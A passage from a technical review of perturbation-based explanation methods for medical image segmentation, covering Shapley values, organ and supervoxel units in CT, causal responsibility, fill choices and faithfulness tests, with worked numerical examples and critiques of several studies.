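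The last row of the table shows that each organ has a Shapley value of 0.20 whether either organ alone is enough, both are necessary, or each contributes separately. If a surgeon asks how much the outline would change if one kidney were missing, the answers are 0, 0.40 and 0.20 respectively, so the Shapley value is right only in the last case. Reporting the interaction alongside the Shapley values would distinguish the three cases.

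The sign can be misleading too. Take Dice against the network's own original mask, so the intact scan scores 1.00, and suppose that *v* is 0.90 with only B intact, 0.20 with only A intact and 0.50 with neither. Removing A from the real scan lowers the score by 0.10, so A is supportive. Its Shapley value is

$$\tfrac12\big[(0.20-0.50)+(1.00-0.90)\big]=-0.10.$$

The value is negative because A worsens the network's output when B is missing, but B is always present in the real scan. With nine organs, the comparison with the intact scan makes up only one ninth of an organ's value. Another ninth comes from scans with all eight other organs removed, which is close to the situation Jiang and colleagues consider uninformative.

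*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* also cites a 2020 argument by Kumar and colleagues that Shapley-based importance has mathematical and semantic limits, especially when features depend on each other and readers want a causal interpretation. Intervening on the image avoids part of this problem, but Shapley values still average over incomplete images.

Exact values require the score of every coalition. Nine territories have 2⁹ = 512 coalitions, 20 have about a million, and 300 have more than anyone could ever run. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, samples some of the coalitions and fits a weighted linear model to their scores:

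$$v(S)\approx\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i.$$

With suitable weights, the fitted coefficients approximate the Shapley values, but the linear model can still describe the network poorly. In the redundant case, it predicts a score of 0.70 with one organ intact, while the true score is 0.90.

### Organs and supervoxels in CT scans

In April 2026, Brioso and colleagues adapted KernelSHAP to three-dimensional segmentation. They used whole-body CT scans of 40 patients with blood cancers who received radiotherapy of the bone marrow and lymphatic system. They trained an nnU-Net, a U-Net that configures itself for each dataset, on 32 of the scans to outline the lymph nodes and spleen as a single class. They then explained its predictions on the other eight. An average scan has 237 × 512 × 512 voxels, or about 62 million.

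The software draws a cube around the chosen target area and enlarges the cube to take in the surrounding voxels that can influence the prediction there. Only content inside the larger cube ever changes. Brioso and colleagues divided it in several ways:

- Organs: TotalSegmentator, another segmentation network, outlines the anatomical structures, and each one is a unit. There are about nine per cube.
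- Regular supervoxels: the software places points in a lattice, arranged like stacked oranges, and assigns each voxel to the nearest point. The resulting blocks ignore anatomy.
- Organ-aware supervoxels: the software cuts the regular blocks along organ borders, so no unit mixes two organs.

To remove a unit, they set its voxels to −1024 Hounsfield units, the CT density of air.

They computed each map for four target scores. The true-positive score sums the class's logits over the voxels in both the original and the new mask, then divides by the size of the target area. The Dice score measures the overlap between the two masks. The "soft" variant adds the logits of voxels in the original mask and subtracts those of voxels found only in the new mask. The false-positive score uses only these new voxels.

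To run the network on a large scan, the software processes overlapping blocks and merges the results. Brioso and colleagues store the logits of every block from the unaltered scan. If a coalition leaves a block unchanged, the software reuses the stored logits, which gives the same output as running the block again.

| | Organs | Regular | Organ-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | about 9 | several hundred | several hundred |
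| Coalitions | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Blocks reused | 32.4% | 15.0% | 30.2% |
| Seconds per coalition | 3.58 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Total time per map | 1 h 02 min | 2 h 32 min | 2 h 03 min |

Reuse at these rates speeds up the computation by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 at most, so an explanation for one target area still takes an hour or more. For the organs, much of this time may be unnecessary, because nine units have only 512 coalitions. Running each coalition once would take about half an hour and give exact Shapley values instead of estimates.

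Brioso and colleagues tested the maps by removing units one at a time, once from the highest value down and once from the lowest up. Each cell in the next table gives the average drop in the score when the highest-ranked units are removed first, followed by the average gap in score between the two orders. Both numbers are scaled so that 1 is the drop from removing every unit.

| Target score | Organs | Regular | Organ-aware |
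|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Dice | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.99 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.70 |
| Soft Dice | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.76 |
| False-positive | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.82 / 0.67 |

Regular supervoxels score best on every measure except the last. Brioso and colleagues caution against relying on this result, because regular blocks can contain the target itself, and a network can't outline lymph nodes that have been replaced with air. The effect is large in their unscaled figures, where the average drop in Dice is 0.986 for regular blocks and 0.202 for organs. With regular blocks, Dice collapses almost as soon as the first few are removed. Dividing the organ figure by its scaled value of 0.77 gives a loss of roughly 0.26 when all the organs are removed together, which leaves Dice at about 0.74. The corresponding loss is about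 0.29 for organ-aware units and almost 1 for regular ones.

The maps therefore divide up different shares of the prediction. The values of the regular blocks account for all of it, including the trivial part that depends on the target being visible. The organ values account for only about a quarter, presumably because most of the target lies outside the organ masks and stays visible. A fairer comparison would first remove the target's voxels from the regular blocks. Bhati and colleagues note that a faithful map is not automatically clinically meaningful, and here the maps that did best on the test mostly show that the network can't outline the target when it is hidden.

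Brioso and colleagues favour organ-aware units as a compromise. In one scan they show in detail, parts of the same organ had opposite signs under the false-positive score, which a single value for the whole organ would have hidden. They call their results preliminary because they tested on eight scans, and they did not ask clinicians whether the maps were useful.

### A false-positive score that should be zero

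The false-positive score has a problem of its own. For a coalition with predicted mask *P*_m, original mask *P*₀, target area *R* and class logits *z*, it is

$$S_{FP}=-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_x R(x)\,\mathbb{1}\big[P_m(x)=1,\ P_0(x)=0\big]\,z(x).$$

Only voxels inside the target area and outside the original mask contribute to the score. Brioso and colleagues define the target area as a subset of the original mask, so no such voxels exist and the score should be zero for every coalition. Soft Dice should therefore equal the true-positive score, because there are no new voxels to subtract.

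The published unscaled false-positive results are small but not zero, and soft Dice differs slightly from the true-positive score for every kind of unit. The software must therefore have scored some voxels outside the original mask, perhaps all those in the cube around the target area. The results may be sound, but they don't match the definition.

Even with a wider target area, the score counts voxels that the network adds after losing part of its input, which are not false positives in the usual sense. On the intact scan, the new mask is the original mask, so the score is zero however many healthy voxels the network has wrongly marked. A unit with a negative value contributes to such additions in incomplete scans, but it may have nothing to do with the mistakes in the original mask. Explaining those mistakes would require replacing *P*₀ with the expert's annotation and choosing a target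 area that contains a mistake. Brioso and colleagues have annotations for their scans, so they could do this without collecting new data.

### Choosing the units

The CT study shows how strongly the units affect the result, and work on image classifiers shows other ways they can do so. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses shapes that an algorithm finds in the image, and these shapes can be nested. A pixel stays visible as long as at least one active shape contains it. Suppose a lesion and a dark spot within it are both units. While the lesion is active, switching off the spot changes nothing, so the spot's value comes entirely from coalitions without the lesion. The overlap between units causes this redundancy, which would appear for any network.

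Fixed units also can't be refined later, so a poor initial division of the image leads to a poor explanation, as *ShapBPT* (2026) points out. *ShapBPT* instead builds a tree by merging similar neighbouring pixels step by step into larger regions. The method starts from the large regions and keeps splitting the one with the highest total value until it reaches its limit on runs. This concentrates the runs where the network's evidence seems to be, but if one half of an organ supports the prediction and the other half opposes it equally, the total is zero and the method may never split the organ. Brioso and colleagues found opposite signs inside single organs, which suggests that such cases exist.

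The most valuable regions can overlap a good deal in what they contribute. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divided a photograph into 247 regions and selected ten of them while penalising synergies, its term for interactions between regions. This selection had 27% less total value than the ten regions with the highest Shapley values, but 67% less total synergy. Much of what the top ten regions contributed had depended on their being together.

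### Responsibility

Shapley values average over coalitions. The theory of actual causation, which Halpern and Pearl developed, instead asks how far the real situation is from one in which a given region would be decisive. If *k* other regions have to change first, the region's responsibility is

$$r=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

In the redundant case, the kidney becomes decisive once the stomach is removed, so *k* = 1 and its responsibility is 1/2. With three organs that are each sufficient, its responsibility would be 1/3. If the network needs both organs, the kidney is decisive even with the stomach present, so its responsibility is 1. Unlike the Shapley value, responsibility differs between the redundant case and this one.

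Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, build a tool called ReX on this theory. They define an explanation as a smallest set of pixels that preserves the classification when everything else is masked. Finding one exactly is intractable, so ReX approximates:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible and masked rectangles, and compute each rectangle's responsibility.
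3. Divide the responsible rectangles again, and continue until they contain fewer than 10 pixels.
4. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the results.
5. Starting from a masked image, restore pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

Their definition of responsibility doesn't match the algorithm in step 2, however. The algorithm uses 1/(*k* + 1). The definition uses 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the region. Applied to the two organs, with "the outline survives" in place of "the class stays the same", they give opposite results:

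| | Either organ is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 1/2 | 1 |
| Definition | 1 | 1/2 |

Chockler and colleagues' example, in which two rectangles are necessary together and get 0.5 each, follows the definition. The algorithm's formula starts from the intact image and measures how much one must remove before a region becomes necessary, whereas the definition starts from a fully masked image and measures how much one must restore to bring the prediction back. The same contrast between necessity and sufficiency separates occlusion from learned masks, and a user needs to know which of the two a responsibility map shows.

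For ResNet50, a standard classifier, ReX's explanations covered 4.3% of the image on average on one set of photographs, compared with 8.3% for Grad-CAM and 77.4% for KernelSHAP. Chockler and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP may not be a natural fit for images. However, they ran every tool with its default settings, so the result is little evidence of how KernelSHAP would perform with well-chosen units such as organs. Comparing explanations by size also favours ReX, because it is designed to find minimal sets.

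A single minimal set can be misleading if there are several. ReX found four separate explanations for one picture of a starfish. Strobel, Azeem and Leue computed all minimal causes for small networks with yes-or-no inputs and found more than one in 68.7% of cases (*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, 2026). They also object to treating inputs as independent. In a case study on food assistance, ignoring the links between inputs such as income and expenses more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of these were spurious.

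Chockler and colleagues reply, in effect, that pixels are different because masking some of them never changes the others. This holds for questions about the network but not for questions about patients, since removing a real spleen would shift the organs around it.

### A version for segmentation

ReX needs a yes-or-no outcome, which a classifier provides because its top class either stays the same or changes. A segmentation version would have to set a threshold on the target score, and the choice of threshold can change the result. In the column of the first table where each organ adds its own share, the score is 0.90 with both organs present, 0.70 with one missing and 0.50 with both missing. If the outline counts as preserved at 0.80 or above, removing either organ changes the outcome, so the algorithm's formula gives each a responsibility of 1. At a threshold of 0.60, either organ alone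 is enough to preserve the outline, so each gets 1/2. Reporting responsibility over a range of thresholds would show whether a ranking is stable.

The target area would have to stay visible throughout, because otherwise the smallest set that preserves the outline would be mostly the object itself, as with the regular supervoxels. A responsibility score also has no sign, so finding misleading territories would require testing for a different outcome, such as whether the mistake disappears when the result is compared with an annotation.

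ReX saves time by assuming that responsible pixels lie inside responsible rectangles. This assumption could fail if a network relied on scattered context, such as many small vessels spread across the abdomen. Working in three dimensions also means testing more combinations. Halving a scan along each axis produces eight boxes with 255 combinations, compared with 15 for four rectangles. At Brioso and colleagues' speed of about 3.6 seconds per run, a single division would take about 15 minutes.

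With nine organs, exact Shapley values require 512 runs, so no approximation is necessary. The same runs also give the effect of each organ alone, every joint effect, every interaction and the responsibility of each organ at any threshold. The calculation takes half an hour with one fill and about 25 hours with 50.

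## What to put in place of the removed content

A segmentation network needs a value for every pixel, so an experimenter can't take content out of an image without putting something else in its place. Any measured effect therefore compares the original content with a particular fill. Suppose a ruler lies beside a skin lesion, Dice is 0.80 on the original photograph, and an experimenter tries four fills for one patch of the ruler:

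| Fill | Dice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain skin | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Piece of another ruler | 0.80 | 0 |
| Piece of a lesion | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Black | 0.83 | +0.03 |

The ruler patch is supportive compared with plain skin and misleading compared with black, and it has no effect compared with another ruler. All four numbers are correct. Averaging over fills doesn't remove this dependence on the fill, because the average depends on how often each kind occurs. If 70% of the fills are skin, 20% lesion and 10% ruler, the average effect is −0.048. If the fills came from a collection with larger lesions and were, say, 50% skin, 40% lesion and 10% ruler, the average would be −0.060, even though the network and the explained image are the same.

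### What each fill removes and adds

| Fill | What it removes | What it adds | An image on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | All original content | A dark square with sharp edges | A photograph with a dark background, where almost nothing changes |
| Mean colour of the dataset | All original content | A flat square | Even skin that already has this colour |
| Blur | Fine detail | Smoothness | Smooth skin, or a large dark lesion that stays dark |
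| Added noise | Little, unless the noise is strong | Grain | Any image on which weak noise does nothing and strong noise does damage |
| Air density (CT) | All tissue | A hole in the body | Lungs or gas-filled bowel, which are mostly air already |
| Crop from another image | All original content | Seams, and sometimes a hair or a lesion | Clear skin that receives a piece of lesion |
| Generated inpainting | Whatever the surroundings don't predict | What a second network considers likely | The middle of a ruler, which the second network may redraw |

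Blur and added noise differ from the other fills because they leave some of the original content in the image. *Explaining by Removing* turns this into a formal condition. Write *F*(*x*, *S*) for the output on image *x* when only the pixels in *S* keep their content. For any two images *x* and *x*′ that agree on *S*, a proper removal must give

$$F(x,S)=F(x',S).$$

Two photographs that differ only inside a patch should give the same output once the patch's content is removed. Blurring doesn't ensure this, because a blurred lesion is still darker than blurred skin. The paper's example is a mountain, which is too large for blurring to remove. Blurring a whole organ in a CT scan would have the same problem.

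A fill with the mean colour passes this test if the mean comes from the dataset, but not if it comes from the patch itself. It needs only one run, but *Explaining by Removing* points out that using it in place of an average over many fills assumes that the model is linear. For example, suppose half of the fills are dark and half are bright, and both lower Dice from 0.80 to 0.70. The average effect is then −0.10. But the mean of these fills is a mid-grey close to the original skin, and filling with it leaves Dice at 0.80, so the single run shows no effect.

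For CT scans, Brioso and colleagues chose a fill value of −1024 Hounsfield units because it is common outside the body in scans and doesn't introduce false dense tissue. But the size of the change then depends on the organ. The fill lowers liver, at roughly 50 units, by more than 1,000 units, but lowers lung, at about −800, by only a little over 200. A low value for the lungs in the resulting map may therefore be partly due to this smaller change. Filling the liver also leaves a liver-shaped hole that no patient has. Brioso and colleagues acknowledge that the fill may create artefacts unlike the training data, and they plan to try inpainting.

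### Criteria for a good fill

Hu and colleagues set two conditions for an intervention in image restoration. It should be meaningful, so that it changes the content of the patch, and harmless, so that the patch still looks like part of a natural image. They reject blurring because it barely changes flat patches, and filling the patch with black because it creates a square that contrasts sharply with its neighbours.

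Jiang and colleagues have three criteria for segmentation:

- Contextual disruption: the fill must break the relationship between the patch and its surroundings and substantially change the content.
- Distributional plausibility: the altered image should still resemble the images in the test set.
- Attributability: the change must have a clear target, so that the experimenter can trace the network's response back to it.

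Disruption and plausibility correspond roughly to Hu and colleagues' two conditions. Attributability depends less on the fill than on how many patches change at once, which is a reason to replace them one at a time.

The argument against using black in image restoration doesn't necessarily apply to segmentation. Hu and colleagues consider blackening acceptable for networks that output class probabilities, because these respond to an image's overall meaning, whereas restoration networks are sensitive to small changes in brightness. Segmentation resembles both tasks, since it assigns classes but must also place their borders to the pixel. Gipiškis found that a network sometimes labelled black squares as part of the object, which suggests that black can cause problems in segmentation too.

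A more serious problem is that disruption and plausibility can conflict. No fill fully meets both criteria for a patch in the middle of a thick retinal vessel, because the vessel enters on one side and leaves on the other, so the surroundings nearly determine what lies between. A fill that continues the vessel is plausible but changes very little, while a fill without it leaves an eight-pixel gap that a healthy eye wouldn't have. The criteria needn't conflict on clear skin, where the surroundings don't determine whether a hair crosses a given patch, so adding one changes the content but keeps the photograph believable.

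### A realistic patch in an unrealistic image

PdCR's crops come from 1,965 skin photographs and 170 retinal photographs that Jiang and colleagues set aside for this purpose. Although every crop is real image content, the altered image can still look unrealistic. For example, a crop of pale skin leaves a bright square on darker skin, and a hair in the crop is cut off at the crop's edge.

In an 8 by 8 patch, 28 of the 64 pixels (44%) lie along the seam, next to pixels from a different photograph. The share is 75% at 4 by 4 pixels and 12% at 32 by 32. Hu and colleagues expect smaller patches to do less harm, which is reasonable because the seam is shorter in total. However, a smaller patch also has less content relative to its seam, so a larger share of the measured effect may come from the seam.

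An experimenter could estimate the seam's effect by rotating the original patch by 180 degrees and pasting it back. This keeps every colour in the patch but misaligns its edges with the surrounding image. On plain skin, where pixel arrangement hardly matters, any effect of the rotation would come mostly from the seam. If other crops had effects of the same size, the map would contain little information about the original content.

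A crop can also introduce a false lesion. Lesions in the skin dataset HAM10000 are relatively large, so random crops will often contain pieces of them. Suppose 10 of the 50 fills for a patch of clear skin contain lesion and each lower Dice in a nearby target area by 3 points, while the other 40 show only skin and have no effect. The average effect is −0.6 points, so the map marks the patch as supportive. The network does do better with clear skin there than with a second lesion, but a reader would probably conclude that it uses something in that skin, and the 40 skin fills show that it doesn't. Reporting separate averages for skin fills and lesion fills, here 0 and −3 points, would prevent this misunderstanding without extra runs.

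### Evidence from image restoration

Hu and colleagues tested how much the source of the fills changes CEM's maps, though only for super-resolution. They computed the maps for their test images with crops from DIV2K, a collection of natural photographs, and again with crops from a second collection, Flickr2K:

| Network | Source of fills | Supportive patches | Misleading patches | No effect | Average range of effects |
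|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinIR | DIV2K | 22.85% | 18.75% | 58.40% | −0.28 to 1.04 dB |
| SwinIR | Flickr2K | 23.24% | 19.89% | 56.87% | −0.30 to 1.01 dB |
| RCAN | DIV2K | 31.07% | 21.38% | 47.55% | −0.31 to 1.17 dB |
| RCAN | Flickr2K | 30.85% | 21.14% | 48.01% | −0.31 to 1.14 dB |

In CEM, a positive effect indicates support. For a third network, SRResNet, the shares differ by at most 0.02 percentage points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the choice of library makes little difference.

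This is good evidence that CEM's summary figures are stable, but it doesn't establish that the individual maps are. Two maps could each mark 23% of the patches as supportive without marking the same ones. Hu and colleagues show a few pairs of maps that look alike, but they don't apply the similarity score they use to compare fast maps with full ones. The test was also fairly easy because both libraries are broad collections of natural photographs, so swapping them changes the sample of fills much more than the kind of content the fills contain.

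When they took the fills from the explained image itself, the maps in their example for SwinIR and RCAN were completely different. They advise against such fills because one scene may not represent natural images in general. That makes sense if the aim is to compare the patch with typical content. But the result also shows that the source of the fills can change a map drastically, which isn't apparent from the figures for the two libraries. In a photograph of a striped facade, most crops from the same image would contain more stripes, so the experiment would measure the effect of replacing stripes with other stripes.

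Example maps for the same three networks show similar shapes at different patch sizes. This suggests that the broad pattern of influence doesn't depend on one particular grid, but without numbers, we can't tell how many patches change sign.

None of these ablations involves segmentation. Jiang and colleagues report choosing PdCR's patch size, target area and number of fills through their own ablation studies, but the library result needs separate evidence in medicine because medical datasets are much narrower than DIV2K. Skin photographs from one clinic may share a camera, a light source and a limited range of skin tones, so they are less varied than a library of natural photographs but more varied than a single image. A direct test would be to explain the same photographs with fills from two clinics, compare the maps patch by patch, and count how many strong effects keep their sign.

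### Independent or conditional fills

Behind these practical choices lies a theoretical dispute about whether a fill should take account of the rest of the image. Let *x*ₚ be the content of patch *p* and *x*_rest everything else. An experimenter who fills independently draws *b* from the contents that the patch has across all images and computes

$$\mathbb{E}_{b\sim P(X_p)}\big[f(x_{\mathrm{rest}},b)\big].$$

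An experimenter who fills conditionally draws only from contents that occur together with these particular surroundings:

$$\mathbb{E}_{b\sim P(X_p\mid X_{\mathrm{rest}}=x_{\mathrm{rest}})}\big[f(x_{\mathrm{rest}},b)\big].$$

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent fills, because conditional fills restore the link between an input and the rest, which brings back the confounding that the intervention was meant to remove. They therefore call conditional fills conceptually wrong and warn against "improving" software such as KernelSHAP by making its fills more conditional.

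*Explaining by Removing* uses probability theory to argue for conditional fills. If a network estimates the probability of a lesion from a whole image, its estimate from part of the image should be the average of its whole-image estimates over all the ways the missing part could look, weighted by how likely each is given the visible part. The paper proves that, for any given distribution of images, this average is the only estimate consistent with the rules of probability. Filling with black is consistent with them only for an imaginary distribution in which the missing pixels are always black.

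The earlier two-input example shows why the choice of replacement matters. Suppose the inputs are two pixels, *f* returns the first and ignores the second, and the only images are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are equally common. We want to explain the image (1, 1). As in the section on territories, an effect is the original output minus the altered one.

With independent fills, pixel 1 becomes 0 in half of the runs, so the average output falls from 1 to 0.5 and the effect is 0.5. Changing pixel 2 has no effect. With conditional fills, the fill must be 1 because the remaining pixel is 1. Replacing either pixel therefore changes nothing, and the map is blank even at pixel 1, which fully determines the output.

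Shapley values with conditional fills are wrong in a different way, because they give credit to a pixel that the network ignores. With both pixels removed, the average output is 0.5. Restoring either pixel raises it to 1, because the conditional fill copies that pixel's value into the other one. Restoring the remaining pixel then adds nothing, so each pixel gets 0.25.

These results favour independent fills, but independent fills also test the network on the images (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. For *f* this is harmless. Now consider a second network,

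$$g(x_1,x_2)=3x_1-2x_2.$$

It returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), as *f* does, but −2 for (0, 1) and 3 for (1, 0).

| Values for pixel 1 / pixel 2 | Network *f* | Network *g* |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time, independent fills | 0.50 / 0 | 1.50 / −1.00 |
| One pixel at a time, conditional fills | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Shapley values, independent fills | 0.50 / 0 | 1.50 / −1.00 |
| Shapley values, conditional fills | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

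Conditional fills can't distinguish the two networks, because *f* and *g* agree on every image that occurs, but independent fills show that pixel 2 has a strong negative influence on *g*. This influence arguably doesn't matter to someone who only cares about images like those in the dataset, where the two networks are interchangeable. But if a new clinic's camera produced images in which the two pixels differ, *g* would give very different answers from *f*, and only independent fills would have revealed that risk beforehand. This seems a strong argument for using independent fills with medical networks, which often end up in hospitals other than the ones that supplied their training data.

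Janzing and colleagues also compared the two approaches numerically. They used linear models, including some trained on smartphone movement data, because the correct credit for each input is then known:

$$\alpha_j\,(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j]),$$

where α_j is the weight of input *j*. They found that independent fills came closer to this standard. However, the standard is itself the effect of replacing one input independently of the others, so the comparison was bound to favour them. Linear models also behave the same way on unrealistic inputs as on realistic ones. A neural network may not, so the experiment couldn't reveal the main risk of independent fills.

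The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *Explaining by Removing* acknowledges that conditional fills can make a feature look important even if the model doesn't use it, and says that interventional approaches may be preferable for users who want to know how a model calculates its predictions. It recommends conditional fills for discovering relationships in the data and for detecting hidden influences, such as bias from a sensitive attribute. A causal effect map describes the network's calculation, so both papers support using independent fills for it, even though these fills produce unrealistic images.

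### Between the two

PdCR's fills are independent of the surroundings, but they don't follow Janzing and colleagues' recipe exactly. Applied literally, that recipe would fill a patch with content from the same position in other images, while PdCR takes its crops at random positions. Both are interventions, but they compare the original patch with different content. In photographs of the retina, the corners are usually black, so fills from the same position would nearly always be black too, and the effect of a corner would be close to zero. Random crops would put bright tissue into the corner, and the effect could be large.

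Janzing and colleagues draw all the inputs they replace from their joint distribution, so the new values still fit together. An experimenter who replaces a whole territory, such as the liver, should therefore take the entire fill from one other patient. Filling each patch from a different scan would leave seams throughout the organ.

Inpainting is the practical form of conditional filling. *Explaining by Removing* notes that each fill from a perfectly trained generator would be a sample from the true conditional distribution. The paper also cites Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), who used generated fills in occlusion and two other methods and reported better results on many metrics. Inpainting has the weakness shown in the two-pixel example. If an experimenter removes one patch of a ruler, a good generator will restore it from the rest of the ruler, and the effect will be zero however much the network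 relies on rulers. Removing the whole ruler at once avoids this, because the generator is then unlikely to draw another. Inpainting therefore suits territories better than small patches, as long as the generator can fill the larger gap convincingly.

A compromise is to condition the replacement only on the pixels next to the patch. PredDiff, a method that *Explaining by Removing* describes, conditions on groups of bordering pixels. An experimenter using crops from other images could do something similar by keeping only crops whose edges roughly match the colours around the gap. This would remove the most obvious seams and still leave the content of the patch independent of distant parts of the image. Edge matching wouldn't help in the middle of a vessel or a ruler, where it would again restore the original content.

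Developers can also change the network instead of the fill. If they hide random parts of the training images, the network learns to treat the hiding colour as missing information, and images with hidden parts are no longer unlike its training data. *Explaining by Removing* proves that a network trained perfectly in this way gives the same output as averaging over conditional fills, provided the choice of hidden parts doesn't depend on the image. Alternatively, developers can keep the original network unchanged and train a second one to imitate its outputs on incomplete images. The hiding colour should be a value that real images don't contain, because otherwise the network can't distinguish a hidden part from a dark corner. With either method, the explanation applies to the new network, so a clinic that already uses the original would still have to check whether the two behave the same way.

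## Which maps pass tests of accuracy

Nobody knows beforehand which parts of an image a network relies on, so a heatmap cannot be checked against a correct answer. Most tests instead alter the image according to the map and rerun the network. If hiding the regions that the map ranks highest greatly lowers the target score, those regions matter to the network. Such a test is itself an intervention, so its result depends on what replaces the hidden regions, and it may favour maps made with similar interventions.

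### Deletion and insertion

In March 2026, Sakib and colleagues published a benchmark of such tests for segmentation. Their target score *s* is the mean class probability over the annotated object. The deletion test takes the 20% of the object's pixels that the map ranks highest, fills them with a mean value and measures the relative fall in the score:

$$\mathrm{TDD}=\frac{s(x)-s(x_{\text{hidden}})}{s(x)}.$$

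The insertion test starts from an image filled with the mean value, restores the same 20% of pixels and measures how much the score rises.

Suppose a network labels a dog with a mean probability of 0.80. One map ranks the dog's head highest and another ranks a piece of its back highest, each covering a fifth of the dog:

| | Head | Back |
|---|---|---|
| Score after hiding this part | 0.48 | 0.72 |
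| Deletion: relative fall | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Score on the plain image | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score after restoring only this part | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Insertion: rise | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The map that favours the head does better on the deletion test and worse on the insertion test. These results can both be right, because deletion tests whether a part is necessary for the model's output and insertion tests whether it is sufficient. Occlusion also tests necessity, while learned masks test sufficiency, so occlusion suits the deletion test and learned masks suit the insertion test.

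Both tests change only pixels inside the object. PdCR leaves its target area intact and maps the surroundings, so the tests would reveal little about the quality of its maps.

### Off-target and stability tests

For the background, Sakib and colleagues hide the 20% of pixels outside the object that the map ranks highest. The off-target drop, ODD, has the same formula as TDD, and the two give a leakage ratio:

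$$\mathrm{LeakAbs}=\frac{|\mathrm{ODD}|}{|\mathrm{TDD}|}.$$

If hiding the background pixels lowers the dog's score from 0.80 to 0.76, ODD is 0.05. For the map that favours the head, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.40, or 0.125.

The benchmark counts a small off-target drop as good, which makes sense only if the network should ignore the background. Suppose the network relies on the grass around a dog, and hiding the grass lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.40. A map that correctly ranks the grass above the rest of the background gets an ODD of 0.50. A map that wrongly ranks an irrelevant piece of sky above the grass gets 0, which counts as better. A map therefore scores worse for showing that the network uses context, which is often what the user wants to find out.

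Stability tests compare the map with a second one made after a slight change to the image. Sakib and colleagues add noise, change the brightness or contrast, blur the image or flip it, and average the correlations between the old and new maps. Brini, Rahal and colleagues (2025), in *SegClarity*, a study of heatmaps for historical manuscripts, look for the largest change instead:

$$\max_{|\epsilon|<r}\big\|\Phi(x+\epsilon)-\Phi(x)\big\|,$$

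where Φ produces the map and ε is a change to the image of size less than *r*. They try ten random changes per image, so they probably miss the worst one.

A map can be stable, barely changing when the image changes slightly, and still be wrong. A method that always returned a blurred copy of the photograph would score well on stability without using the network at all. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (Hsu and Yu, 2026) cites work by Adebayo and colleagues in which several widely used saliency methods gave largely the same maps after the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones. A stability score therefore needs to be paired with this randomization check, in which a good map should change a great deal.

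### PdCR's comparison with MiSuRe and Seg-Grad-CAM

Jiang and colleagues compared three methods on the same twelve networks, whose designs date from 2015 to 2025. They took the ten regions that each map ranked highest and computed an attribution score, where higher is better. The averages over the networks are:

| Dataset | Images | Seg-Grad-CAM | MiSuRe | PdCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 50 | 0.086 | 0.153 | 0.373 |
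| FIVES, retinal vessels | 28 | 0.046 | 0.369 | 0.616 |

PdCR has the highest score for every network on both datasets, but its lead over MiSuRe varies widely. For U-Net on skin lesions, PdCR scores 0.531 and MiSuRe 0.212, while for UNet++ on vessels the scores are 0.996 and 0.929.

Jiang and colleagues report no significance tests. PdCR's overall lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since it wins all 24 comparisons, although the comparisons are not independent because the networks share the same images. The smaller gaps are much less certain. A difference of 0.07 on 28 images could come from two or three unusual photographs. Comparing the methods image by image and resampling the images would give a confidence interval for each difference without new runs.

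It is also unclear what the scores measure. The paper's main text cites earlier work for the metric but doesn't give a formula or name the fill. PdCR's score for U-Net on vessels is 1.074, so the score can't be a drop in Dice on a scale from 0 to 1, a relative drop like TDD, or an average of such drops, since none of these can exceed 1. It may be in points out of 100 or a sum of the drops from several steps. Readers can therefore use the table to rank the methods, but not to tell how much of a prediction depends on the ten regions.

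Seg-Grad-CAM's low scores may be partly due to the bottleneck layer that Jiang and colleagues chose. They also note that the method may fail to produce a result for some cases. If a failed map counts as zero, the average score combines how often the method works with how good its maps are when it does. A user who can choose another layer mainly needs to know the quality of the successful maps.

### Testing a map with its own operation

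PdCR ranks patches by how far Dice falls when it replaces them, and a deletion test rewards maps for ranking patches by how far the score falls when the experimenter removes them. In the simplest version of the test, PdCR can't lose. Write *d*ₚ for the average fall in Dice when patch *p* alone is replaced, *T* for the ten patches with the largest falls, and *S* for any other choice of ten patches. Then

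$$\sum_{p\in T}d_p\;\ge\;\sum_{p\in S}d_p.$$

No ten numbers in a list can add up to more than the ten largest. So if the test replaces one patch at a time with the same kind of fill and adds up the falls, PdCR wins by definition, apart from sampling error. Winning would confirm that the software works, but it wouldn't be evidence that PdCR's map is better than MiSuRe's.

Sampling error can even add to the lead if the test reuses the runs that produced the map. In an earlier example, the estimated effect of a patch with no average effect had a standard error of 0.028 points of Dice with 50 fills. The ten highest-ranked of 1,008 such patches would appear to lower Dice by about 0.08 points each, only because the ranking selects the largest random errors. Drawing new fills for the test removes this bias.

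Replacing several patches together makes the test more informative, because PdCR measures only the effect of replacing one patch at a time. Suppose Dice is 0.80 and three patches, A, B and C, are relevant. Replacing A alone lowers Dice to 0.75. B and C are redundant, so replacing either one has no effect, but replacing both lowers Dice to 0.40. PdCR ranks A first and gives B and C the same score as irrelevant skin. If the test replaces two patches, the two that PdCR ranks highest lower Dice by 0.05, while a map that ranks B and C highest lowers it by 0.40.

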